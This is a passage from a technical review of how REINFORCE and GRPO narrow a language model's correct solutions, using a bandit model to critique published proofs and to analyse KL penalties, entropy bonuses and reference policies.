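2. The update satisfies two conditions, which Dang and colleagues combine under the name "self-enforcing stochastic". On average, more likely good arms gain at least as much as less likely ones, and the changes remain random as long as no good arm has all the probability.
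3. Any update that satisfies these conditions leads to collapse. The odds against the leading arm shrink on average at every step, by a factor that depends on how much probability the other arms still have, so they must tend to zero.

The first two steps hold for REINFORCE, but the third contains an error. Let u be the change in the leader's logit minus the change in another arm's logit. The odds of the other arm against the leader are exp(θ_other − θ_leader), and one update multiplies them by exp(−u). To show that these odds shrink on average, Lemma C.6 needs an upper bound below 1 on the average of exp(−u). The proof only derives a lower bound above 1 on the average of exp(u), using the inequality exp(u) ≥ 1 + u + Au² for a positive constant A.

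For a fixed number, a lower bound on exp(u) would be enough, because exp(−u) = 1/exp(u). It isn't enough for a random quantity. By Jensen's inequality, the average of 1/X is at least 1 divided by the average of X, so both averages can exceed 1. For small steps,

average of exp(−u) ≈ 1 − (average of u) + ½ · (average of u²).

The random term in this formula has a plus sign and increases the odds against the leader, although the proof treats randomness as helping the leader.

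The lemma's proof is wrong, and a numerical example shows that the lemma is false too. The example uses η = 0.1 and probabilities of 82% for the leader, 17% for the other good arm and 1% for the bad arm.

- With probability 0.82, the learner samples the leader, and u = 0.035.
- With probability 0.17, it samples the other good arm, and u = −0.165.
- With probability 0.01, it samples the bad arm, and u = 0.

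The average of exp(u) is 1.0034, as the proof requires, but the average of exp(−u) is 1.0023, so the odds against the leader grow by 0.23% on average, whereas the lemma states that they shrink. A smaller η only delays the problem, because for any fixed η and any fixed split between the good arms, the average of u goes to zero as q does, while the average of u² does not.

### What happens when no errors remain

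The limiting case of two good arms and no bad arm shows what sampling noise does by itself. Every sample now earns a reward of 1. If the learner samples arm 1, θ₁ rises by ηp₂ and θ₂ falls by the same amount. The gap D = θ₁ − θ₂ therefore changes by

- +2ηp₂ with probability p₁,
- −2ηp₁ with probability p₂.

The average change in the gap is 2ηp₁p₂ − 2ηp₁p₂ = 0, whatever the current split. The gap is therefore a martingale, a process whose average change is always zero. At a split of 99/1 with η = 0.1, the gap widens by 0.002 with probability 0.99 and narrows by 0.198 with probability 0.01, so the changes cancel on average.

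With probability 1, a martingale with bounded steps either converges to a finite value or swings without limit in both directions. This one can't converge, because at any finite gap both arms have positive probability and every step changes the gap by at least 2η times the smaller probability. Each arm therefore repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to having all the probability, then loses its lead. Both arms are close to 50% whenever the lead switches, so the larger probability doesn't tend to 1. The update doesn't lead to collapse, even though it satisfies both conditions in step 2 if "at least as much" includes equality.

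However, the swings become extremely slow near the extremes, because the variance of a step is 4η²p₁p₂, which is 25 times smaller at 99/1 than at 50/50. The policy therefore spends most of its time there. Starting from 99/1, where the gap is 4.6, it is about as likely to return to an even split as to reach 99.99/0.01, where the gap has doubled. With η = 0.1, a continuous approximation gives an average of about 240,000 steps to reach one or the other. A training run of a few thousand steps would usually end with the same answer ahead.

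Lochab and colleagues describe the loss of rare solutions as irreversible, because a solution that the learner almost never samples receives almost no reinforcement. In this bandit, each sample of a rare arm has an effect just large enough to balance the many small losses between samples. The arm can recover, but only if the learner happens to sample it unusually often.

*Rate or Fate?* compares sampling noise to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is from one generation to the next. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) argues that the same kind of noise makes GRPO drift among the correct solutions until it fixates on one or a few. In the standard model of genetic drift, the variance of the change in a variant's share w is proportional to w(1 − w), and one variant eventually takes over permanently because a variant without carriers can't return. For softmax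 logits, the variance of the change in share is approximately 4η²[w(1 − w)]³. As the split moves from 50/50 to 99/1, this variance falls by a factor of about 16,000, compared with about 25 in the genetic model. An arm's probability also never reaches zero. Random drift therefore explains long periods of dominance in this bandit, but not permanent fixation.

These calculations support much of what Dang and colleagues conclude. While errors remain, REINFORCE pulls the policy towards the leading good arm on average. Once errors are rare, one arm will usually dominate for a very long time. The average update never favours the weaker good arm, so it doesn't systematically rebalance a policy that SFT has narrowed to 90/10. However, the printed proof doesn't establish that one arm wins permanently. The case without errors doesn't refute Theorem C.1, since in the theorem's setting q is always positive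 and a small pull remains. But once one arm dominates, q falls roughly as 1/(2ηt) after t steps, and the pull weakens with it. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the pull widens the gap by only about 3.5. A valid proof would have to show that such a weak pull eventually prevents the noise from changing the leader.

### Results on stochastic gradient bandits

REINFORCE on a bandit is also known as the stochastic gradient bandit algorithm. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proved that with a small constant learning rate, the probability of choosing the best arm converges to 1 almost surely, even if the rewards are noisy. A follow-up, *Small steps no more* (Mei and other co-authors, 2024), extends the result to any constant learning rate.

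These theorems can't replace Theorem C.1, because both assume that no two arms have the same average reward. In the 2023 paper, the learning rate that guarantees steady progress is proportional to the square of the smallest difference between any two arms' average rewards, which is zero if there is a tie. The proof also relies on the squared length of the gradient,

Σ pₐ² · (rₐ − r̄)²,

where rₐ is an arm's average reward and r̄ is the policy's. Mei and colleagues show that this tends to zero. Without ties, that can happen only if a single arm takes all the probability. In Dang and colleagues' bandit, the expression is also zero for every possible split among the good arms, so its disappearance says nothing about diversity.

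Mei and colleagues do discuss ties. They point out that if arms 1 and 2 have the same reward r and arm 1 is ahead, the average update multiplies p₁/p₂ by

exp[η · (p₁ − p₂) · (r − r̄)],

which is greater than 1 as long as worse arms keep r̄ below r. In Dang and colleagues' bandit, r − r̄ equals q, so this is the pull towards the leader derived above. They conclude that one arm eventually dominates and suggest that extending the argument to random updates would remove the need for their assumption. That extension is the difficult part. A footnote in the same paper gives the example of a random walk with steps of +1 and −1, whose average change is zero but which has no lower limit. The gap between two good arms behaves in a similar way when no errors remain.

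*Small steps no more* lists ties as an open question. It conjectures that the algorithm also works with ties, because under exact gradients, almost no starting point leads to a lasting split between several arms. This evidence, too, concerns the average update and leaves out sampling noise. One of the paper's lemmas applies to ties, because its proof doesn't assume there are none. It shows that, with probability 1, the algorithm samples at least two different arms infinitely often. With two good arms and no bad arm, both good arms must therefore keep reappearing, however rare one of them becomes. If there is a bad arm, the lemma doesn't guarantee this, since the second arm could be the bad one.

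*Small steps no more* simulated a bandit with four arms that had different average rewards, so the theorem guaranteed that the best arm would eventually dominate. With a learning rate of 100, one run in ten was still far from the best arm after a million steps, and with a learning rate of 1,000, three in ten were. These rates are extreme, but the runs show that an inferior arm can dominate for a very long time despite such a long-run guarantee.

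Smaller learning rates can cause the same problem if the arms are nearly tied. In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues studied how small the learning rate must be to make such failures rare. (They also report a potential issue with the 2023 result and offer a fix for two arms.) With two arms, it must be below roughly the difference between their average rewards. In one experiment, this difference was 0.1 and each of 10,000 runs lasted 20,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.05, 0.06% of the runs did worse than choosing arms at random. With a learning rate of 0.5, 15.5% did. Two strategies that both pass the checker almost every time are nearly tied, so REINFORCE may settle on the slightly less reliable one for the rest of training unless its learning rate is very small.

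## GRPO on the same bandit

On average, GRPO moves the bandit policy along the same path as REINFORCE, so it also favours the correct answer that is already most probable. The two algorithms differ once errors become rare. REINFORCE changes the policy after every success, but GRPO changes it only after a mixed group, which contains both correct and wrong responses. Few groups are mixed by then, so GRPO changes the division of probability among the correct answers very slowly.

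### One update from a group of eight

At each step GRPO samples a group of G arms, gives each sample g an advantage A_g, and changes the logits by

θᵢ ← θᵢ + (η/G) · Σ A_g · (1[I_g = i] − pᵢ),

where I_g is the arm that sample g chose. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the pᵢ terms cancel. Each arm's logit changes by η/G times the total advantage of that arm's own samples.

Suppose 7 of 8 samples are correct. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is √(0.875 × 0.125) = 0.331. Each correct sample gets an advantage of 0.125/0.331 = +0.378, and the wrong one gets −0.875/0.331 = −2.65. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that if a fraction m of the group is correct, the advantages are √((1 − m)/m) for correct samples and −√(m/(1 − m)) for wrong ones. *SPPO* (2026) starts from the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G and gives advantages of +0.354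 and −2.47 in this example. Both advantages shrink by 6%, which has the same effect as a slightly smaller learning rate.

The table follows this update with η = 0.1 for a policy with three good arms, A, B and C.

| Arm | Samples | Logit change | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +0.024 | 60% | 60.6% |
| B | 2 | +0.009 | 25% | 24.9% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5% | 4.93% |
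| Bad arm | 1 | −0.033 | 10% | 9.5% |

Arm B's logit rises, but its probability falls slightly because A's logit rises more. Arm C loses about 1.3% of its probability only because it wasn't in the group.

### The average update

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, proved that when rewards are 0 or 1, the average update of GRPO and several related algorithms is the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by a number. Consider one sample, and let s be the number of correct responses among the other G − 1. The sample's advantage can then take only two values, b_s if it is correct and a_s if it is wrong. Averaged over the arms this sample might choose, the update is

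b_s · ∇(accuracy) + a_s · ∇(error rate) = (b_s − a_s) · ∇(accuracy),

because accuracy and error rate add up to 1. Averaging over s gives κ · ∇(accuracy), where κ depends on the accuracy and the group size but not on how the correct arms divide their probability.

In the bandit, a good arm's logit therefore rises on average by ηκpᵢq, and the gap between two good arms changes by

η · κ · q · (p₁ − p₂).

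These are the REINFORCE formulas multiplied by κ. Since κ speeds up the loss of errors and the growth of the gap equally, the quantity conserved under REINFORCE is also conserved under GRPO when steps are small. A policy that starts with 50% errors and a 60/40 split between two good arms again reaches about 83/17 when errors fall to 1%.

If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, κ is exactly 1 − 1/G at every accuracy, which is 7/8 for a group of eight. If it does, κ varies as follows.

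| Error rate | Mixed groups of 8 | κ for groups of 8 | κ for very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | 1.86 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 57% | 2.33 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 2.61 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.64 | 32 |

As group size grows, κ approaches 1/√(q(1 − q)). Davis and Recht point out that in this limit GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √(accuracy), whereas REINFORCE maximises accuracy itself. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives the same arcsine function. Both objectives depend only on accuracy, so neither favours a more even division among the correct answers.

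Lochab and colleagues also derive a pull towards the leading correct answer under GRPO, but they treat the advantage of a correct response as a constant. Their formula contains p₁ − p₂ without the factor q, which implies that the pull keeps growing as the gap between p₁ and p₂ widens. The average advantage of a correct response is actually κq, which is only about 0.026 at a 1% error rate. Their theorem gets the direction of the pull right, but the pull weakens as errors become rarer.

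### Groups without errors change nothing

Implementations typically mask or skip groups whose rewards are all equal, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the probability that a group is mixed, which in the notation used here is

1 − (1 − q)^G − q^G.

For small q this is about Gq, so each tenfold drop in the error rate makes mixed groups about ten times rarer. (Mixed groups are also rare when accuracy is very low, but here errors are rare.)

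Errors themselves disappear slowly. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proved that with exact gradients, the shortfall in reward shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of steps t. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) gives a matching lower bound, so 1/t is the true rate. Mei and colleagues obtained the same long-run rate for sampled updates with a constant learning rate, under their assumption of no ties. For GRPO with groups of eight, κ levels off at √7 = 2.65, so once one good arm dominates, the average update gives

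q ≈ 1/(2√7 · ηt).

Very large groups would do better, because κ would keep growing and errors would fall as 1/t².

With η = 0.1, a group with one error lowers the odds of further errors by about 6%. Reducing the error rate tenfold takes about 35 such groups from any starting point, but these groups become rarer as the error rate falls. Going from 1% to 0.1% takes about 1,700 steps, and going from 0.1% to 0.01% takes about 17,000. The number of steps that change the policy therefore grows only like log t, with about 100 of them between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000.

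REINFORCE, by contrast, still updates the logits when every sample in a group is correct. Suppose it also averages over eight samples per step, with η = 0.1, and both algorithms start from an 83/17 split with 1% errors. By the time errors reach 0.1%, the average update has widened the gap between the two good logits by about 1.0 in both cases. REINFORCE takes roughly 4,900 steps to get there, and sampling noise adds a random change to the gap with a standard deviation of about 1.5, enough to reverse the widening in some runs. GRPO takes about 1,850 steps, only about 39 of which produce an update, and its noise has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so its runs stay close to the average.

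This difference comes from the baseline, the quantity that an algorithm subtracts from the reward. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compared baselines that produced equally noisy gradients on a bandit with three arms, using a variant called natural policy gradient. With a low baseline, the learner tended to repeat actions it had already sampled, which the paper calls committal behaviour. A high baseline made it more likely to try others. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures this by how fast the probability of all other arms would fall if the learner sampled the same arm forever. When that arm is good, the probability falls as 1/t under plain REINFORCE but doesn't fall at all under GRPO, because a group that contains only successes produces no update.

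### Lemma C.9 and the collapse theorem

Dang and colleagues' collapse theorem also covers GRPO, and its proof requires the updates to remain noisy. If the leading arm has probability 1 − ε, the average squared change in the gap between it and any other arm must be at least C₁ε², with the same positive constant C₁ at every step. Lemma C.9 is supposed to establish this bound for GRPO.

The lemma's proof bounds the average over all groups from below by an average over mixed groups alone. It leaves out the probability that a group is mixed, which tends to zero as errors disappear. With two equally likely good arms and groups of eight, the squared change averages about η²/64 in a mixed group. At a 0.1% error rate, only 0.8% of groups are mixed, so the average over all groups is about η²/8,000. This average keeps falling with q, so no constant C₁ can work at every step.

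The proof has two other problems, which matter less than the missing probability. The lemma's lower bound of η²/32 on the average is too high even for mixed groups, because the proof divides by G where it should divide by G². This mistake would affect only the size of the constant. The proof also divides the advantages by the standard deviation, although the definition of GRPO earlier in the same appendix doesn't.

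Even so, the theorem's conclusion is correct for GRPO without a KL penalty. A different argument, which counts only the mixed groups, proves it:

1. As long as the policy makes some errors and has some successes, the next group has a positive chance of being mixed. Until a mixed group arrives, the policy stays the same. With probability 1, there are therefore infinitely many mixed groups.
2. Each mixed group lowers the bad arm's logit by at least a fixed amount and never lowers the logit of a good arm, so the error rate tends to zero.
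3. Each correct sample in a mixed group raises its own arm's logit by at least a fixed amount and leaves the other good arms' logits unchanged. If all the correct samples come from the leader, its lead grows by at least that amount, and the odds of seeing another good arm next time shrink by at least a fixed factor.
4. Because these odds shrink geometrically, the leader has a positive chance of supplying every correct sample in all later mixed groups. This chance has a positive lower bound that holds whenever such a run begins. If another good arm interrupts the run, a new one can start, so with probability 1 some run never ends.

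From then on, one arm's lead grows without limit. This argument doesn't work for REINFORCE, where samples from groups without errors also change the logits and can reverse the lead.

Lochab and colleagues saw one correct answer take over in a toy GRPO run, even from an equal start. *G²RPO*, a 2026 modification of GRPO, is based on the same diagnosis, that GRPO makes correct strategies compete until one dominates. But the bandit approaches the theorem's limit slowly. With one bad arm, the weaker good arm's share falls roughly as 1/√t, so halving it after t steps takes about 3t more. If the policy has a 0.1% error rate and a 93/7 split between the good arms, another 1,000 steps with η = 0.1 reduce the weaker arm's share from 7% to about 6%.

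### Rare arms and unreachable arms

Lochab and colleagues describe a sampling threshold at a probability of about 1/G. An arm with probability p appears in a group with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G ≈ Gp,

so an arm far below 1/G is absent from almost every group. For p = 0.0001 and groups of eight, it appears about once in 1,250 groups.

Under GRPO, sampling this arm raises its logit only if the group also contains an error. The two occur together about once in 2,400 groups at a 10% error rate, once in 18,400 at 1%, and once in 179,000 at 0.1%. The resulting increase is also small. With η = 0.1 and one error in the group, the arm's logit rises by 0.005, while the leading arm's rises by 0.028 if it supplies the other six correct samples.

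The arm's share of the correct set falls with every mixed group that doesn't include it. Its probability usually falls too, but Plyusov and colleagues identify an exception. When wrong answers in the group lose probability, all other answers receive some of it, including correct ones that the learner didn't sample. In a bandit with one dominant good arm and one bad arm, an absent arm gains probability from mixed groups while the bad arm is more likely than the dominant one, and loses probability once the dominant arm is more likely.

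Lochab and colleagues conclude that an arm below the threshold can't recover, but their proof gives a finite average wait of about 1/(Gp) groups before an arm with probability p appears, and nothing in the average update changes abruptly at 1/G. Whether an arm is effectively unreachable depends on how many samples the run draws. In their main experiments, they trained on 10,000 problems for two epochs with eight responses per problem, so each problem got 16 responses. A solution with a probability of 5% has a 56% chance of appearing at least once in 16 responses. For a solution with a probability of 0.0001, the chance is 0.16%, so training on that problem will almost certainly never reinforce it. A strategy with this probability on all 10,000 problems would still appear about 16 times in the whole run. The bandit can't show whether those few successes would help on other problems, because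 its arms share no weights.

### Group size

A larger group is more likely to include a rare correct answer, but also more likely to be mixed. Plyusov and colleagues calculated how often a group produces an update while missing a particular set of correct answers. If that set has probability τ and the accuracy is 1 − q, the probability is

(1 − τ)^G − (1 − q − τ)^G − q^G.

For 90% accuracy and τ = 1%, this probability is 18% for groups of 2, 53% for groups of 8, 70% for groups of 32 and 28% for groups of 128. Small groups often produce no update, while very large groups usually contain the rare answer. Plyusov and colleagues therefore expected medium-sized groups to narrow a policy most.

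They found this pattern in a simulated policy with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct. But unlike GRPO, the simulation gave each sample extra weight in proportion to its action's probability, which favours common answers. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO at five group sizes and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Group size | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
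| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |

The model before RL had a Pass@256 of 70.5%, so groups of eight lowered it the most and groups of two didn't lower it. The average bandit update explains only part of this. Missing a rare answer in most groups doesn't by itself bias the update, because the average includes the few groups that contain the answer. Group size affects the average only through κ, which is always 1 for groups of two and about 1.9 to 2.6 for groups of eight. Groups of two therefore move the policy about half as far or less in the same number of steps, which fits their higher Pass@256. But κ is larger still for groups of 32, so the average update alone would narrow the policy more than with groups of eight. The higher Pass@256 for groups of 32 must have another cause, such as lower sampling noise or the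 effects of shared weights.

### What GRPO does to a narrow policy

Suppose SFT leaves a policy with a 50% error rate and a 90/10 split between two correct strategies. Under GRPO, as under REINFORCE, the average update takes the split to 98.8/1.2 by the time the error rate has fallen to 1%. After that, most groups contain only correct responses, and these leave the split unchanged. The occasional group with both correct and incorrect responses still favours the leading strategy on average, so continuing to train at high accuracy doesn't bring the weaker one back. Under REINFORCE, a long run of luck could do so, but GRPO removes most of the noise that would make this possible.

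GRPO preserves an even split much better. If the two strategies start at 50/50 with the same error rate and η = 0.1, the average pull is zero and only noise can separate them. A rough calculation gives a typical split of about 60/40 when errors reach 1%. Spreading the errors over many bad arms would strengthen the pull and widen both splits further. GRPO can therefore keep much of a policy's initial balance, but it cannot create balance in a policy that SFT has already narrowed.

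## What a KL penalty or an entropy bonus does

When two correct answers earn the same reward, the average update of REINFORCE or GRPO never favours the less likely one. A KL penalty or an entropy bonus adds a term to the objective that treats the two answers differently. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives correct answers the same relative probabilities as the reference policy. If the reference is the SFT model, the penalty therefore preserves the imbalance that SFT created. Using an earlier, more varied model as the reference could in principle undo it. An entropy bonus favours equal probabilities, but it also makes wrong answers more likely. Actual training runs can end far from these optima.

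### The optimum with a KL penalty

Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into a single sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

= −β · Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))].

The values in the last denominator don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum Z gives a probability distribution,

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

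J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

Z doesn't depend on π, so the only optimum is π\*, which gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). Dymetman (2026) derives this in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and concludes that RL with a KL penalty is better understood as matching a target distribution than as maximising a reward.

With a reward of 0 or 1, the factor exp(r/β) is e^(1/β) for every correct response and 1 for every wrong one. The optimum therefore multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct response by e^(1/β), which is 28 at β = 0.3, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 7 × 10¹⁰ at β = 0.04. As β approaches zero, π\* approaches the reference policy with all wrong responses removed. At β = 0, the optimum is no longer unique.

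### Equally rewarded answers keep the reference shares

The probabilities of all correct responses are multiplied by the same factor, so at the optimum their ratios are the same as in the reference policy, for any β. Dang and colleagues prove a version of this for their bandit in Theorem C.10. If REINFORCE with a KL penalty towards the initial policy converges, the good arms end up with the same probabilities relative to each other as they had initially.

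The proof looks for a policy at which the average update is zero. For arm k, this means

p_k · [r_k − β · log(p_k / p_k^ref) − c] = 0,

where c is the same for every arm. If all arms have positive probability, the expression in brackets must be zero. Since all good arms have r_k = 1, they must also have the same ratio p_k / p_k^ref, so their shares match the reference. The printed proof has +β instead of −β. Taken literally, this would make good arms less likely than in the reference policy, but it doesn't affect their shares.

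The theorem's condition is restrictive, because with a constant step size REINFORCE doesn't converge to a policy that mixes several arms. Every sampled success still changes the logits, so the policy keeps fluctuating. The theorem describes only the point where the average update is zero. Dang and colleagues state the result only for REINFORCE, but under GRPO the factor κ changes only the accuracy at that point, not the shares of the correct answers.

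### The choice of reference

Dang and colleagues conclude that diversity can't exceed its initial level, but this follows only because they use the initial policy as the reference. Suppose SFT has left three correct strategies, A, B and C, with shares of 98:1:1, while an earlier model had shares of 40:30:30. The SFT model is right 60% of the time and the earlier model 10%. The table gives the optimum when the penalty or bonus has a weight of 0.1.

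| Added term | Shares at the optimum | Error rate at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | any split | 0% |
| KL penalty towards the SFT model | 98:1:1 | 0.003% |
| KL penalty towards the earlier model | 40:30:30 | 0.04% |
| Entropy bonus, 1,000 possible wrong answers | 33:33:33 | 1.5% |
| Entropy bonus, 1 million possible wrong answers | 33:33:33 | 94% |

At the optimum, the trained policy fully recovers the earlier model's more even shares, and the earlier model's low accuracy does almost no harm. Resetting the reference to the current policy during training, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-R1, has the opposite effect, because the new reference includes any narrowing up to that point.

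An entropy bonus adds α · H(π) to the expected reward, where H is the policy's entropy. It is closely related to the KL penalty, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* points out with the identity

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) · log π_ref(y).

If the reference policy is uniform, the last sum is a constant, so an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r(y)/α). All correct responses are equally likely, but each wrong response still has e^(−1/α) times the probability of a correct one.

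This is a serious problem for language, where wrong responses vastly outnumber correct ones. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of 100 tokens. Even if 10⁴⁰⁰ of them were correct, α would have to be below about 0.004 for the correct ones to hold most of the probability.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the KL penalty and the entropy bonus as protection against collapse, because every response keeps a non-zero probability at the optimum. But this guarantee is weak, because a strategy can have a non-zero probability and still be too rare for sampling to find.

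### How fast a penalty restores lost strategies

A favourable optimum helps only if training gets close to it. Suppose RL starts from the 98:1:1 policy, uses the 40:30:30 model as its reference, and makes so few errors that the reward no longer affects the shares. If a is A's share, b is the share of B and of C, and D = log(a/b), the exact gradient of the KL penalty changes D at each step by

−3ηβ · a · b · (D − log(4/3)).

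The factor a · b makes this slow when B and C are rare. With η = 0.1 and β = 0.04, the value that DeepSeek used for DeepSeekMath, shares of 50:25:25 take about 3,600 steps to reach. With β = 0.001, the value for DeepSeek-R1, they take about 145,000. (The bandit's η isn't comparable to a language model's learning rate, but the time is proportional to 1/β in both calculations.)

While the policy still makes errors, the reward also hinders recovery. At a 1% error rate, GRPO with groups of eight widens A's lead several times faster than the penalty with β = 0.04 narrows it. The penalty becomes the stronger effect only when errors are much rarer.

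These figures assume the exact KL gradient, as Theorem C.10 does. Computing it would require a sum over all possible responses, so real training estimates it from sampled ones. The simplest estimator in effect adds

−β · log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

to the reward of each sampled response. In the example with β = 0.04, a correct response earns 0.96 if it uses A and 1.14 if it uses B or C. The estimate is right on average, but about four fifths of the pull towards the reference comes from the 2% of samples that use B or C. If SFT has made a strategy so rare that a run never samples it, the run never collects its bonus.

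*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes that many RL frameworks prefer another estimator, called k3:

k3 = π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π).

The average of k3 over the policy's own samples is the usual KL penalty, the reverse KL divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref), and unlike the plain log-ratio, k3 is never negative. But if a framework adds k3 to the loss and differentiates it directly, the average gradient is that of the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO implementations may therefore penalise forward KL unintentionally.

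The optimum under forward KL is β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equally rewarded answers again keep their reference shares. In the 98:1:1 example, the average pull towards the 40:30:30 reference is about seven times as strong as under reverse KL, but 98% of it comes from samples of B and C. Forward KL also leaves more errors. With β = 0.04 and a reference accuracy of 50%, the error rate at the optimum is 2%, compared with practically zero under reverse KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that reverse KL worked better for its method on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than the task required. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), among other work, studies the choice of estimator.

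### Small differences in reward

Shares match the reference only when rewards are exactly equal. From the formula for π\*, the ratio of two responses at the optimum is

π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β].

GX-Chen and colleagues stress that the exponential grows quickly. A reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 at β = 0.1, by about 22,000 at β = 0.01 and by more than 10⁴³ at β = 0.001. An entropy bonus magnifies reward differences in the same way. A bonus for good formatting or a small penalty for length could therefore almost eliminate a correct strategy. Forward KL magnifies differences less. With β = 0.01 and two responses equally likely in the reference, a difference of 0.1 leads to odds of about 20 to 1. But *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* proves that a large enough reward gap relative to β concentrates the optimum on one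 strategy under forward KL too.

Differences can also arise under a binary reward. Suppose method A leads to the right answer 95% of the time and method B 85% of the time. If training could adjust each complete response separately, it would remove the failed attempts of both methods, and the odds of A against B would rise only by a factor of 0.95/0.85 = 1.12. But if training can change only how often the policy uses each method, not how often the method succeeds, the optimum depends on the methods' average rewards, 0.95 and 0.85. At β = 0.01, the odds of A against B then rise by a factor of about 22,000.

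A higher reward can also help a rare response. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one group of actions had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 in the reference policy, while another had a reward of 1 but a log-probability of −5.95. The formula gives them equal probability at

β = (1 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) = 0.132.

The trained policy preferred the more familiar actions at β = 0.15 and the better-rewarded ones at β = 0.10, as predicted.

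GX-Chen and colleagues use the same relationship to even out the correct answers. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes the good response z with the highest reference probability and changes the reward of every other good response y to

r(z) + β · log [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)].

With shares of 98:1:1 and β = 0.01, strategy A earns 1, while B and C earn 1.046. This small bonus makes equal shares the optimum. But like the sampled KL penalty, MARA can reward only responses that the policy samples.

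A low β causes a different problem when the network can't represent π\* exactly. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies on a problem with three correct responses, whose reference shares are 20:44:36. One policy keeps these shares and is 93% accurate. The other is 98% accurate but puts 90% of its probability of a correct answer on a single response. From his numbers, the narrow policy scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.064, because the extra five points of accuracy then outweigh its larger KL penalty. He argues that lowering β tends to push a real network towards a few correct responses, even though π\* keeps all of them. A network that can combine high accuracy with the reference shares would avoid this problem.

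### Whether training preserves several answers

In a simple setting, a KL penalty preserves diversity as the theory predicts. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) trained a policy over 100 actions, divided into four blocks, two of which earned a reward. The initial policy had a peak in each block. GRPO kept probability on both rewarded blocks for every KL coefficient β above zero.

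They compared GRPO with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees a correct response and acts as the teacher. The student then learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Self-distillation collapsed onto one rewarded block at every β. The block that was slightly more likely at the start supplied more of the demonstrations, and each demonstration led the teacher to favour similar actions. With a KL penalty towards the base model π₀, the optimum is proportional to

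π₀(y) · exp[(1/(1 + β)) · average of log(π₀(y | demonstration) / π₀(y))].

Under GRPO, the KL penalty preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers because they all receive the same reward. When the training signal comes from demonstrations, the penalty preserves the ratio between two correct answers only if the demonstrations support both equally. If the demonstrations mostly resemble the more likely answer, that answer's lead grows even at the optimum.

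The 100-action experiment tested whether training preserves diversity, because both blocks had substantial probability from the start. Language models have been less reliable even at preserving it. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. The optimal policy has the same ratio of 1s to 2s as the base model. Yet across a range of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the base model favoured. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

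This collapse must come from the path that training takes, since it can't be a property of the optimum. Sampling noise is one possible cause. In the bandit with two good arms, no errors and an even reference, REINFORCE with a KL penalty changes the gap D between the logits by an average of −2ηβp₁p₂D per step, while the noise has a variance of 4η²p₁p₂. In a continuous approximation, the long-run distribution of D peaks at an even split only if β is greater than η/2. With a weaker penalty, lopsided splits are the most common, even though the optimum is even. Training may also pull the model towards the leader while it is still learning the format, and a weak penalty reverses this only slowly.

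Nicolicioiu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs, with a KL penalty in every run. Several routes led to the target, each through a different category of words, such as birds or fruits. Models trained with GRPO used more categories than those trained with self-distillation, but still relatively few. Adding an explicit reward for diversity increased the number considerably, so training with the KL penalty alone had left some of the available variety unused.

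### KL penalties compared with replay

The most informative test of KL weights is in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces ModeBench, a set of tasks that each have several correct solutions, with a checker that identifies which solution a response uses. In PantryPlan, the model picks ingredients that meet nutritional limits, and each valid set of ingredients counts as a separate strategy. In MathIR, it selects a sequence of operations that solves an equation, and strategies differ in their intermediate equations. In Graph, it finishes colouring a graph so that neighbouring points have different colours.

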